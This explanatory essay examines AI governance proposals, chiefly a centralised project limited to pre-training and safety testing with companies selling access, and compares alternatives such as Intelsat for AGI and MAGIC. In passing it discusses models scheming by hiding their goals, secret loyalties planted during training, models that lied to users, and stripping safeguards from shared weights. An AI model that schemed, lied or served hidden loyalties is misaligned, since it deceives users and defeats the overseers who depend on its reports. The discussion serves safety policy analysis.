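# Limiting a centralised AI project to pre-training and safety testing, with private companies fine-tuning and selling access

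## How a frontier model is built and sold

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A small number of private companies build these models, and a company that offers a well-known chatbot has usually trained the underlying model itself. A government might one day merge this work into a single project. In the short research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Davidson and Hadshar asked whether that would be wise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task a human can.) They suggested in passing that such a project might do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, while competing companies adapt the models and sell access. The suggestion is hard to understand without knowing what the stages are and who does them now.

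### From raw data to a paying user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of building and releasing a model into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the product after release. In practice the stages overlap, and different developers sometimes handle different ones. For example, a hospital might want software that reads scans and drafts notes, and some company has to build the model that the software will run on.

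The company's staff and outside data workers first collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and convert the rest into a form a model can train on. They can also take out examples that contain dangerous knowledge, so one safety decision comes before training. Some firms already own much of the raw data. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for these models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted that Google and Meta were training on data from their own platforms, including YouTube and Facebook.

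The next step is pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training software feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one (for text, usually the next fragment of the passage) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. Besides the dataset, this requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a "base model", in effect a very large file of weights. It holds a broad stock of information but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with a list of further questions, because it was trained only to produce plausible continuations.

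Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. Korinek and Vipra divide the costs into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area, and a low cost for each use after that. One base model can serve a hospital, a law firm and a travel agent, which spreads the pre-training cost over many customers.

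Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, or a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring results more likely. People rate how helpful answers are, and a program can check mathematics or computer code. Post-training produces a new set of weights for the same network.

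A model's developer normally does the general post-training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Other post-training adapts the model to a particular customer, who often has better data for this than the developer. In an example from Korinek and Vipra, a healthcare provider fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4 on its own records of treatment patterns. Since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from bigger models alone.

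Before release, the developer also tests the model for catastrophic risk, meaning whether it could cause or enable harm on a global scale. The testers need a version of the model, a list of threats (help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, a model operating outside anyone's control) and tasks that stand in for those threats. The company uses the resulting estimate of what the model can do to decide on safeguards and release. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

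Companies mostly do this testing themselves, under their own rules. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that only a small number of regulatory regimes have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so testing has no fixed place in the sequence.

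Before the hospital can use the model, engineers have to connect it to other software: a screen to type into, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and links to files and databases. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Scaffolding is the part of this software that gives a model tools, memory and multi-step procedures, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model's developer writes scaffolding for its own products, and anyone else with access to the model can also write some.

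Someone then has to host the model, which means keeping its weights loaded on chips in a data centre and computing an answer to each request. Developers host their models on machines they own or rent. Customers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, though individuals more often pay a monthly subscription. The hospital could buy API access directly, or buy a finished radiology tool from a software firm that pays for API access.

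The last kind of check is specific to how the system will be used. For a hospital's radiology tool, it covers whether the tool reads that hospital's scans accurately, whether it respects patient privacy, and who is liable when it misses a tumour. The finished system is judged against the rules of the trade to decide whether to use it for that purpose. A model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still be useless at radiology. The firm that builds the tool, the institution that buys it and the sector's regulator share responsibility for these checks. Korinek and Vipra saw no reason to exempt AI models from sector rules on liability, professional licensing and ethics, but they also found that the law often does not address liability when an AI system acts in the real world.

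After the sale, the developer collects feedback, fixes faults and keeps the model current, often by fine-tuning it further instead of repeating all of pre-training. The model the hospital uses in its second year may therefore have different weights from the one the testers evaluated in the first.

### Weights and API access

A company can let others use its model by giving them the weights or by selling them API access. A recipient of the weights can run the model on any suitable machine, copy it, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, without telling anyone. With API access, the company keeps the weights and every request passes through machines it controls. It can log or refuse requests, change the price, replace the model overnight or cut a customer off.

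Handing over weights is also hard to undo. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, let anyone download their weights and cannot recall them afterwards. Selling weights to a few companies under contract is less drastic, but the seller still depends on those companies to keep the weights secure and honour the terms.

Other arrangements fall in between. For example, a developer can offer fine-tuning over the network. The customer uploads examples, and the developer's machines use them to adjust a copy of the weights. The customer can use that copy but never receives it, and can change how the model behaves only in the ways the developer allows.

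Developers can also use API access to copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They need only the teacher's answers, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since the teacher has to exist first, but it can reduce the value of a company's weights even if the company keeps them secure.

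### Effective compute

The amount of computation behind a model is a rough guide to its capability. It is only rough, because methods improve, and a developer with better algorithms gets more out of the same chips. Effective compute corrects for this. It is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

effective compute = computation × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose an older model took 100 units of computation to train. A new one takes 400 units, and its algorithms achieve with one unit what the older algorithms needed three units to achieve. The new model therefore has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute, and a developer using the old algorithms would need 1,200 units to match it. The factor of 4 is realistic, since Korinek and Vipra put the growth of computation in frontier models at 4.1 times a year over the preceding 15 years.

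What a rule requires can depend on how computation is measured. An appendix to the Forethought note includes the idea of requiring a leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with 10 times less "effective FLOP" than its best model (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). In the example, the developer would have to sell the older model because it has a twelfth of the new one's effective compute. If the rule counted raw computation instead, the developer would not have to sell it, because the older model used a quarter as much as the new one.

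Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, though, so they have to estimate it. One way is to train models with the old and new methods and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same score, but the answer may depend on which score they pick. The measure also covers only training, so it excludes gains from extra computation when the model is used, which have contributed a good deal to recent progress.

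### Who does the work today

The leading developers do nearly all of this themselves. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before offering shares to the public. It trains and tests its Claude models and builds products on top of them, including a chatbot, a coding agent and an agent for office work, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It sells use of the models by the token and by subscription. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

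The same machines serve all these purposes. Anthropic's filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Less than a third of the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides capacity between these last three uses.

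Anthropic relies on other firms for hardware and sales. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's chips and in Amazon's data centres, and on Google's chips as well. Claude's weights therefore sit partly on hardware that other firms own, though Anthropic decides what happens to the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude to their own cloud customers, bill them, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

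Google handles more of the stages itself. It designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, and its subsidiary Google DeepMind trains and tests the Gemini models. Korinek and Vipra recorded that by 2024 Google had built generative AI into Gmail and Google Documents and was trying it out in search. Google also invests in its rival Anthropic, supplies it and resells its models. In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

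The industry already has some division of labour, mostly in chips and data centres at one end and in resale and specialised tools at the other. One company normally handles the steps in between, from pre-training through general post-training and testing to the first API sale.

### What "centralised" means

Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. A reader who commented on the note argued that it is also centralisation if one body decides who may train which models, when and by what methods. In reply, the authors' side reserved the word for a situation in which "there's just one project doing pre-training". Under this definition, neither rules that enforce good safety practice nor a gatekeeper who approves new training runs would count as centralisation.

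The narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes a single developer from several licensed developers under a very strict regulator. In this sense, a centralised project is the only project in a country or bloc allowed to pre-train frontier models. It is still centralised if fifty companies adapt and sell its models.

The definition does not specify who would own the project. The Forethought note assumes substantial involvement by the US government, which could amount to nationalisation, though it describes lighter forms of involvement as more likely. The definition applies only to the West, which in the note mostly means the US, and China would continue its own projects.

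Two worries motivate the debate. The first is that competing developers have a reason to race each other to build more capable models, and may neglect safety in the hurry. The second is concentration of power: a single body, or the few people who direct it, would gain too much control over a technology that everyone else has come to depend on.

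## The case for a project limited to pre-training and safety testing

The whole proposal would fit on one page. At the end of their note, Davidson and Hadshar list designs they would like others to work on, including a centralised project that may only pre-train models and test their safety. The project would have to share near-frontier models, which are somewhat weaker than its best, with several private companies that would fine-tune them and sell access. A more detailed comment beneath the forum version of the note calls the body a "Pre-Training Project" and lists which tasks belong to it and which to the companies.

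Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that several projects would be better than one. They suggest the limited project as a way to make a single project less dangerous, and neither text argues for centralisation. They think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the gap between the two arrangements.

### Who would do what

Under the comment's proposal, the project would do pre-training, tests for global catastrophic risk, and any post-training those two tasks need. More than five companies would fine-tune the tested model and sell access to it. The Forethought note adds examples of rights that a single project might have to give up. The table combines the two texts.

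| Activity | Pre-training project | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes; only the project may increase the effective compute | Not at the frontier |
| Catastrophic-risk testing | Yes | Not among their tasks |
| Post-training | Only what pre-training and testing need, including making AI research agents and checking whether post-training methods are safe | Fine-tuning |
| Scaffolding and products | No | Yes |
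| Selling API access | No | Yes |
| Safety tests for a particular use | No | Yes |
| Advertising, media investment, political lobbying | No | No limit proposed |
| Any other business | No | No limit proposed |
| Sharing near-frontier models | Has to share them with the companies | Receive them |

Both texts define the limited project by what it may do, and the comment's author says explicitly that everything else is forbidden. Specific bans appear in another passage of the note, where Davidson and Hadshar list possible safeguards for any single project, such as limits on making money, paying for advertisements, investing in media companies and lobbying. A list of permitted tasks is much stricter than a list of bans, because a project under bans alone could do anything the drafters failed to foresee.

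The permitted list includes AI research agents, which are models trained to do AI research themselves, for example by writing training code and running experiments. The project would presumably want such agents to help it build the next model. But Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a later note, identifies the ability to do AI research as the most worrying capability. Once AI can fully automate that research, progress could become extremely fast, and a small lead could become decisive. The division of tasks therefore keeps the project out of radiology and customer service but leaves it with what may be the most powerful use of its models. The proposers do not explain how anyone would confine the agents to improving models.

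### The benefits its proposers claim

The comment's author says the arrangement could be "the best of both worlds", meaning it would stop the race between Western developers without the usual concentration of power.

The race would stop because only one project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training. Companies could still compete on fine-tuning and products, but they could not train bigger base models. The project would have no Western rival to beat. It could still feel pressure from China, as the comment's author concedes, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that teams within one project can race each other. The rule also would not stop a race in post-training, the source of much recent progress.

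Read literally, the rule would let a company pre-train its own model as long as it stayed below the highest effective compute already reached. Suppose the project's best model took 1,000 units of computation. If algorithms then became four times as efficient, a company could match it with 250. A regulator who counted only chips and running time would have to lower the limit whenever methods improved. Otherwise, companies could exceed the project's effective compute while staying under the limit. The comment does not discuss this.

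The limited project also could not steer the technology to its private advantage. A developer that sells products can favour its own or refuse to supply a competitor, but the project would have no products to favour. The companies would decide what to build, and if one turned a customer away, the customer could try the others.

Competition between the companies should also protect users from a monopoly price. In the discussion beneath the note, one reader observed that AI services sold for close to the cost of running the models, because several models were about equally good. A single project with a big lead could charge far more. Hadshar replied that it could even keep its best model to itself, using it to entrench its position while selling weaker ones at a large mark-up. In principle, the limited project addresses both problems. More than five companies would sell versions of the same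 model, so any that raised its price would risk losing customers, and the duty to share near-frontier models would limit how much the project could hold back. However, the project would remain the companies' only supplier at the frontier, and competition between the companies would not limit what it charges them.

The same reader gave a toy example of why companies might not enter the market. Suppose it costs $10 million to start selling a model, including an API, a web interface and a team to watch for misuse. A lone seller makes $100 million. If several firms sell, the price falls to the cost of running the model, and each firm loses its $10 million. Every firm might then prefer to stay out. The reader thought this unlikely, since a basic service may be cheap to set up and customers do not always switch to an equally good rival. The example concerned competing developers, but it fits downstream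 companies even better, because they would all start from the same model. To earn back their costs, they would have to make products different enough for customers to pay extra. If they could do little more than resell the model, few of them might last, so fine-tuning and scaffolding are essential to the economics of the proposal.

The project would also have less political influence. According to the comment, this influence could come from the enormous profits from selling AI services and from the project's own superhuman AI, which it might use to lobby or shape public opinion. Without retail sales, most of the profits would go to the companies, and the bans would cover the use of AI. Neither text restricts lobbying by the companies, so some of the influence would move to them, though split between more than five firms with competing interests.

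These bans limit how the project can influence politics, but politicians could still do a lot with it. A President could direct it informally, for example, without the project lobbying anyone. Davidson and Hadshar expect any AGI project to work closely with the US government, and they expect closer ties if there is only one project, since officials have limited attention and there is only one President. They list limits on those ties as a possible safeguard but do not describe any.

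The last claimed benefit is wider access. Competition gives sellers a strong incentive to offer better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project lacks this incentive because no rival forces it to release its best system. The proposal restores some of the incentive by having companies compete to sell access, and replaces the rest with the project's duty to share its models. One reader objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits of AI. Hadshar answered that even a brief period of massive power imbalance would make totalitarianism significantly more likely. The proposers therefore see broad access partly as a safeguard against whoever controls the best models, though it would be a weaker one if the companies' models lagged far behind the project's own.

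### One model on its way to a hospital

The two texts leave much undecided. Suppose, for example, that the project plans a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one, and that a hospital will eventually use a version of it to read scans.

Someone has to approve the training run, but the proposers do not specify who owns the project, who appoints its managers, who could overrule them or who pays. A developer normally recovers the cost of training through sales, so a project with restricted rights to make money would need taxpayers or the companies to cover its costs. The comment's author wants close monitoring but does not say who should do it.

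The project trains the model, turns one copy into a research agent and tests another for catastrophic risk. Suppose the testers find that the model gives a trained biologist real help in making a dangerous pathogen, but gives a novice little help. The proposal has no threshold for passing, so someone would have to decide whether this model passes. It also doesn't specify what would happen to a model that failed. The project might delete it, or it might withhold the model from the companies and keep using the research agent, in which case every failed test would widen the gap between the project and everyone else.

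If the model passes, the companies are entitled to a near-frontier model, but neither text defines how near. The 10-fold rule in the note's appendix was for a different situation, in which a leading developer has to sell weights to its rivals. If that rule applied here, the companies would get the previous model as soon as the new one was finished, because the new one has exactly ten times as much effective compute. If the new model had only five times as much, the previous model would not qualify, and the companies would get an older one.

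They would also need to know what form the model comes in. Davidson and Hadshar write of sharing "access", which could mean weights or an API. If the companies received the weights, they could adapt the model as they liked, but thieves would have more than five extra places to steal it from. If they received API access, the project could cut off any company, and would regain much of the control over use that the proposal is supposed to take away.

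The texts do not make clear who would do the general post-training that turns the base model into an assistant. If the project did it, the project would decide how the model responds to contested questions in every product built on it. If each company did it, the testers would have approved a model that behaves quite differently from anything on sale. Under the comment's proposal, the project would check whether post-training methods are safe, so it could presumably advise the companies on which ones to use, but nothing in the text requires them to follow its advice.

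Somebody then has to choose the companies, of which there must be more than five. The proposers do not say who may apply, whether the project could drop a company that criticised it, or whether one investor could own shares in several. Suppose a medical software firm gets access, fine-tunes the model on radiological images, connects it to a hospital's records and checks that it reads scans accurately. The firm is clearly responsible for these checks, but it is less clear whether anyone repeats the catastrophic-risk tests on the fine-tuned version, who pays if it harms a patient, and who can order its withdrawal.

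Gaps like these are normal in a first sketch, and some are details that a legislature could fill in. Others determine whether the claimed benefits would exist at all. The most important are whether companies get the model's weights or access through an API, how far the shared model is behind the project's best one, and what rules apply to research agents.

### The proposers' own doubt

The commenter thinks more work is needed to find out whether anyone could robustly limit the project's power this way. Davidson and Hadshar are more pessimistic. When they wrote the note, they had seen no plan that was close to robust enough, and they asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful.

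Their reason is that the safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". When several developers compete, one that withholds its best products loses customers to the others without any enforcement. A single project would lose nothing by withholding them unless an official noticed and acted, and the government could also repeal the rules.

Some abuses might not visibly break any rule. Davidson and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in a model to serve the interests of a particular person or group. For example, a model might give advice that subtly favours its developer. They think such loyalties would probably be easier to install in a single project, since fewer independent experts could expose them. But they also mention that fierce competition gives the head of a company an excuse to skip proper checks. In the limited project, a loyalty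 planted during pre-training could end up in every downstream company's products, even if the project never lobbied or advertised.

### Later designs

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 fill some of these gaps, and some divide the work between the project and private companies differently. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) deals most directly with approving and stopping training runs. It recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject major decisions, particularly about training new models and giving systems wider permissions. Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make an affirmative case that it was safe to proceed. It would also have to report at regular intervals, when training reached certain amounts of computation, and when someone detected a worrying capability.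 These measures would suit a project limited to training and testing, and protection for whistleblowers would give its monitors a source of information inside the project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes a coalition of democratic countries that would ban frontier training outside a joint project and contract out the development to one or more companies. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. But deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so US allies could block the US, a check that the limited project of 2024 lacked. The joint project would still decide on deployment, so the design protects against abuse by spreading votes among governments instead of taking that decision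 away from the project.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a different route to a single project. The US and its allies would set up a public-private partnership that gradually absorbed most, and perhaps all, of the largest training runs. They would not ban private training runs, but the partnership would get most of the advanced chips first. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one, and warns of a "one-size-fits-all approach to pre-training". That warning also applies to the limited project, because every company that adapted its models would inherit the same choices of data and method, along with any mistakes in them.

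Shared pre-training can also appeal to governments that don't want to restrain a leader. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries other than the US and China pool pre-training as shared infrastructure for their efforts at the frontier. They could also pool specialised data and the work of cleaning and labelling it. The main attraction is that they could afford to keep up. They have talent to draw on, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries.

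The Forethought note on differential development departs furthest from the 2024 design. It would replace the monopoly on all frontier pre-training with an international project that has a monopoly only on training that is both very large and aimed at dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research, designing chips or engineering pathogens. Companies could train big models for other purposes, either with permission or under a law that bans training of the restricted kind. They could sell the resulting models, and governments could subsidise especially helpful ones, such as AI for forecasting. Because so few companies can afford runs of this size, the project could audit them periodically or place its own supervisors inside them.

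This version would leave companies far more freedom and preserve some variety in pre-training. But it relies on judging what a model is for, which is harder than judging whether someone has pre-trained one. One reader of the note doubted that anyone could clearly define which AI meaningfully automates AI research. Third parties might also fine-tune a permitted model until it had the prohibited capabilities, a risk acknowledged in the note.

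## The case for one project that also controls use

Under the 2024 proposal, private companies would decide how to use a model once the project's testers had approved it. The opposing view is that the central body should decide which models to release, who gets them and for what purposes, and should be able to withdraw them later. One reason is that testers can't foresee everything. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) note in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that some capabilities of today's models became evident only after millions of people had used them. If dangers can appear that late, a central body that can stop the next training run has good reason to want control over the current model too.

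Some critics of centralisation accept part of this argument. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) sees serious reasons for concern about a single project reaching AGI first, but he also has a major worry about decentralised development, which may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

### Each new system as a gamble

Aaron Scher gave the most detailed argument in a comment on the 2024 note, though he was comparing one developer with several and did not discuss downstream companies. He imagines an urn in which each ball is an advanced AI system that someone might build. Some are "aligned", meaning they do what their developers intend, and others are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Building a system is like drawing a ball without knowing which kind it is. More developers means more draws, and a single misaligned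 system could be catastrophic.

Scher mentions a 5% risk of misalignment as an example. If every draw has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* draws is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each developer independently carries a 5% risk, the total risk is 9.75% with two developers and about 26.5% (1 − 0.95⁶) with six. To bring the total down to 5%, each of the six would have to reduce its risk to about 0.85%.

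The real numbers could be very different. Scher thinks the draws are only "somewhat independent". If all six developers relied on the same safety method, its failure would affect them all, so six draws would be little worse than one. Merging the developers could also change the risk per draw. Scher expects racing to make developers cut corners, so a merger might lower the risk, but a badly run project might raise it. A careless project with a 10% risk would be more dangerous than six careful developers with a 1% risk each, a combined risk of 5.9%. Another reader opposed a US project in the near future because they expected the President to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers.

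A single project can also make many draws, because each new model it trains counts as one. Scher therefore wants the project to inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when it is confident of the result. A project that trained new models as fast as it could would lose much of the benefit.

Finally, the argument works only if a bad draw does more harm than a good one can prevent. Scher thinks it would, because he believes attack is easier than defence. People die easily, a few well-chosen threats might be enough to seize control, and engineered pandemics seem easier to start than to stop. He concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be hard. But if one developer builds an aligned system and another builds a misaligned one three months later, he doubts that the head start would help much.

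### Whether downstream companies add draws

In the limited project, whether each downstream company adds another chance of producing an unsafe model depends on how far its training changes the model. Connecting the model to a hospital's database does not change its weights, and fine-tuning it on radiological images changes them for a narrow purpose. But a company might also spend months on reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for finishing long tasks without supervision, and the resulting model could behave in ways that the project's testers never saw.

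Suppose the project's own model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and each of six companies independently adds a risk *q*. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × (1 − *q*)⁶.

| Risk added by each company | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 30.2% |

If the companies change very little, the limited project is about as safe as a project that controls everything. If each company's training is as risky as building a new system, the total risk is higher than the 26.5% for six separate developers, because the project would also run its own research agents, making seven sources of risk instead of six. These figures are only illustrative, and neither Scher nor the proposers calculated them, but they show how much the risk depends on what the companies may do to the model.

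A central body that controlled use could limit how many times the model is fine-tuned, and so how many chances there are of producing a dangerous version. For example, it could approve one finished version and let companies build software around it without changing the weights. That would be safer if the companies' fine-tuning is the main danger, but customers would lose much of the variety that competition is supposed to bring.

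Customers might not make the companies more careful either. In a later exchange beneath the note, Scher said that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including him, had switched to them because they were more capable. He expected companies to fix faults that users notice, but a misaligned model might behave well in everyday use, giving customers no reason to avoid it. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on consumer pressure, but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better.

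### More attempts, and more defenders

Hadshar replied to the original argument by saying that more projects also means more attempts at alignment. The same arithmetic then favours having several developers. If each of five developers has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable way to align advanced AI, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds.

Davidson added that a single responsible developer could change the situation for everyone. It could share an alignment method that works for more capable systems, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous systems, or show that careful development can also be profitable. Scher estimated that these, if they happened, would have about a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk. He also doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

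Hadshar's other reply was that a misaligned system is more dangerous when it is the only powerful one. If there were several, the aligned systems could help people detect and resist the misaligned ones. The two sides really disagree here, because Scher thinks the defenders would usually lose. Davidson thought one good developer would outweigh one bad one at the capability levels of the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. He later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

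These replies support the limited project less strongly than they support having several developers. A flaw in the shared pre-training could affect every company's version, including those meant to catch problems in the others, so the companies' attempts would not be fully independent. The companies could still try different ways of correcting the model. The arrangement would therefore keep some of the extra attempts that worry Scher but lose some of the independence that Hadshar values.

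### Stopping one project

A single project may be easier to pause. One reader pointed out that fewer people would need convincing, and Hadshar agreed. Another reader gave the example of early signs that a model was scheming, which means hiding its real goals until it has a chance to act on them. A single project could stop to study the problem, while a developer with competitors would worry about losing ground. Davidson and Hadshar think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

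A related note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines a plan for the US to pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, and to use that month to convene other countries and draft treaties. Forethought says the plan might be feasible if countries could agree quickly, but is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

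The argument so far supports any single project, including the limited one. Control of use matters if customers already have the dangerous model. A project that runs the model itself can switch it off, whereas one that has given the weights to six companies has to rely on all six to stop running it, and on none of them having lost a copy.

The companies could make it easier or harder to pause training. In a comment about Anthropic, Scher wrote that a business funded by large expected profits is poorly suited to a long pause. He suggested that AI companies prepare other sources of income, such as cheap, weak models. In the limited project, downstream companies could keep selling existing models while pre-training stopped, so they might survive a pause fairly well. But their customers would still be waiting for the next model, and the companies might lobby for the project to resume training.

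Davidson and Hadshar warn that if the US centralised development to beat China, slowing down could become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. The reader who first made the pausing argument also conceded that a government could easily stop several developers if it already supervised them closely. The advantage of a single project is therefore clearest where regulation is weak.

### Who should hold the power

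Another argument for public control of use is political. Someone has to decide how an AI system should behave, and developers usually set this out in a document called a constitution or model specification. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) suggests that whoever makes this decision for the first AGI might end up with the powers of a world government. This could happen after a large enough "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that no competitor can catch up.

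If so, MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have elected governments in charge than a company. Corporate boards have no record of governing political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would make decisions for everyone. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that a government-led project is best overall, since governments face fewer checks than companies do.

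This argument is stronger against one private developer than against the limited project, where no single company would control the technology. But someone would still have to decide which rules apply to every company's version. If companies could remove every rule during fine-tuning, the public would have little say in how the most capable systems behave. If some rules had to stay, the central body would already have some control over use.

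Central control could also put all the power in the hands of one political leader, so MacAskill and Hadshar want several countries to share control. In their simple model, each leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This again assumes the leaders' choices are independent. One reader responded that international governance should withstand failures that occur together, and the same political movement could bring authoritarians to power in several countries at once. Another objected that no democracy has been tested in a situation where its officials could seize so much power so quickly.

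### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill developed these ideas into a detailed design, with a draft treaty, in the 2026 Forethought note on an international project. He named the design after Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Governments would own the project, make the decisions and contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models. The limited project would instead have the central body build the model and let companies decide how to use it.

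MacAskill wants one project to have a monopoly on building AGI, at least for a short time, so that it could slow down at crucial moments. The monopoly would also let the project ban especially dangerous uses and speed up helpful but less profitable ones. The project could not control use in this way if it had to give its models to any company that met the conditions.

The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, including non-members that comply with the limits on training. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

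Ordinary matters would need a simple majority, and major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The major decisions include whether to deploy a model or release its weights, which companies get the contract to develop AGI, and whether private companies may receive intellectual property and commercial rights. They also include limits on the model specification, for example to prevent a model from being loyal to a single country or person.

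The two-thirds rule might not stop the US from making major decisions alone, because the draft treaty doesn't specify how to count shares held by companies. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were left out of the count, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. The separate rule that two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) must agree would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits it.

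Under MacAskill's treaty, member countries would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to show that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This leaves some room for large models outside the project if they are for other purposes. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. The threshold applies to training in general, while the 2024 proposal limits only the effective compute used in pre-training. A downstream company that did an enormous amount of reinforcement learning could therefore need approval under the treaty, but would not break the 2024 rule. The treaty does not settle whether the computation already used to train a model counts when another company trains it further.

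| Function | Limited project | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Building frontier models | The project pre-trains them | Contracted companies build them |
| Paying for training | Not specified | Members and other investors |
| Catastrophic-risk testing | The project | Required, under a policy that needs a two-thirds vote |
| Setting rules for the model's behaviour | Not settled | Member governments limit the specification by a two-thirds vote |
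| Deciding on deployment | Companies decide how to use and sell near-frontier models | Two-thirds vote |
| Releasing weights | Not settled | Two-thirds vote |
| Adapting and selling models | More than five companies | Only companies that receive commercial rights by vote |
| Profits | Mostly to the companies | To the project's investors and countries in good standing |

Under MacAskill's rules, the members could vote to create a market very close to the limited project's by releasing the weights to six companies and giving each the right to adapt and sell the model. They could also give those rights to one company, or to none. The 2024 proposal requires sharing, so companies would not need a new vote for every model. This protects competition better but makes it harder to withhold a model that passed its tests and still worries the people in charge.

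Governments would also have a financial interest in the decision. The limited project would not sell AI services, but the members of Intelsat for AGI would receive a return on their investment. Their votes on deployment could therefore affect their own income, and they might be tempted to grant one company exclusive rights if it offered a high enough price.

MacAskill would keep outside access fairly narrow. Countries in good standing could buy API access to the models the project chose to open up. He also proposes physical safeguards against a US takeover, including kill switches in the data centres. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, though he worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentration of power. His treaty would be temporary, and countries would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever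 came first.

### MAGIC and a "CERN for AI"

The MAGIC proposal would centralise much more. Hausenloy and colleagues want one highly secure institution to be the only place in the world that develops advanced AI. Member countries would ban training runs above a set threshold everywhere else, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. Companies could still make narrow AI below the limit. *Taking control*, also published in 2023, recommends the same institution, with an isolated computer network and a worldwide cap on computation. In that paper, MAGIC would also help prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally.

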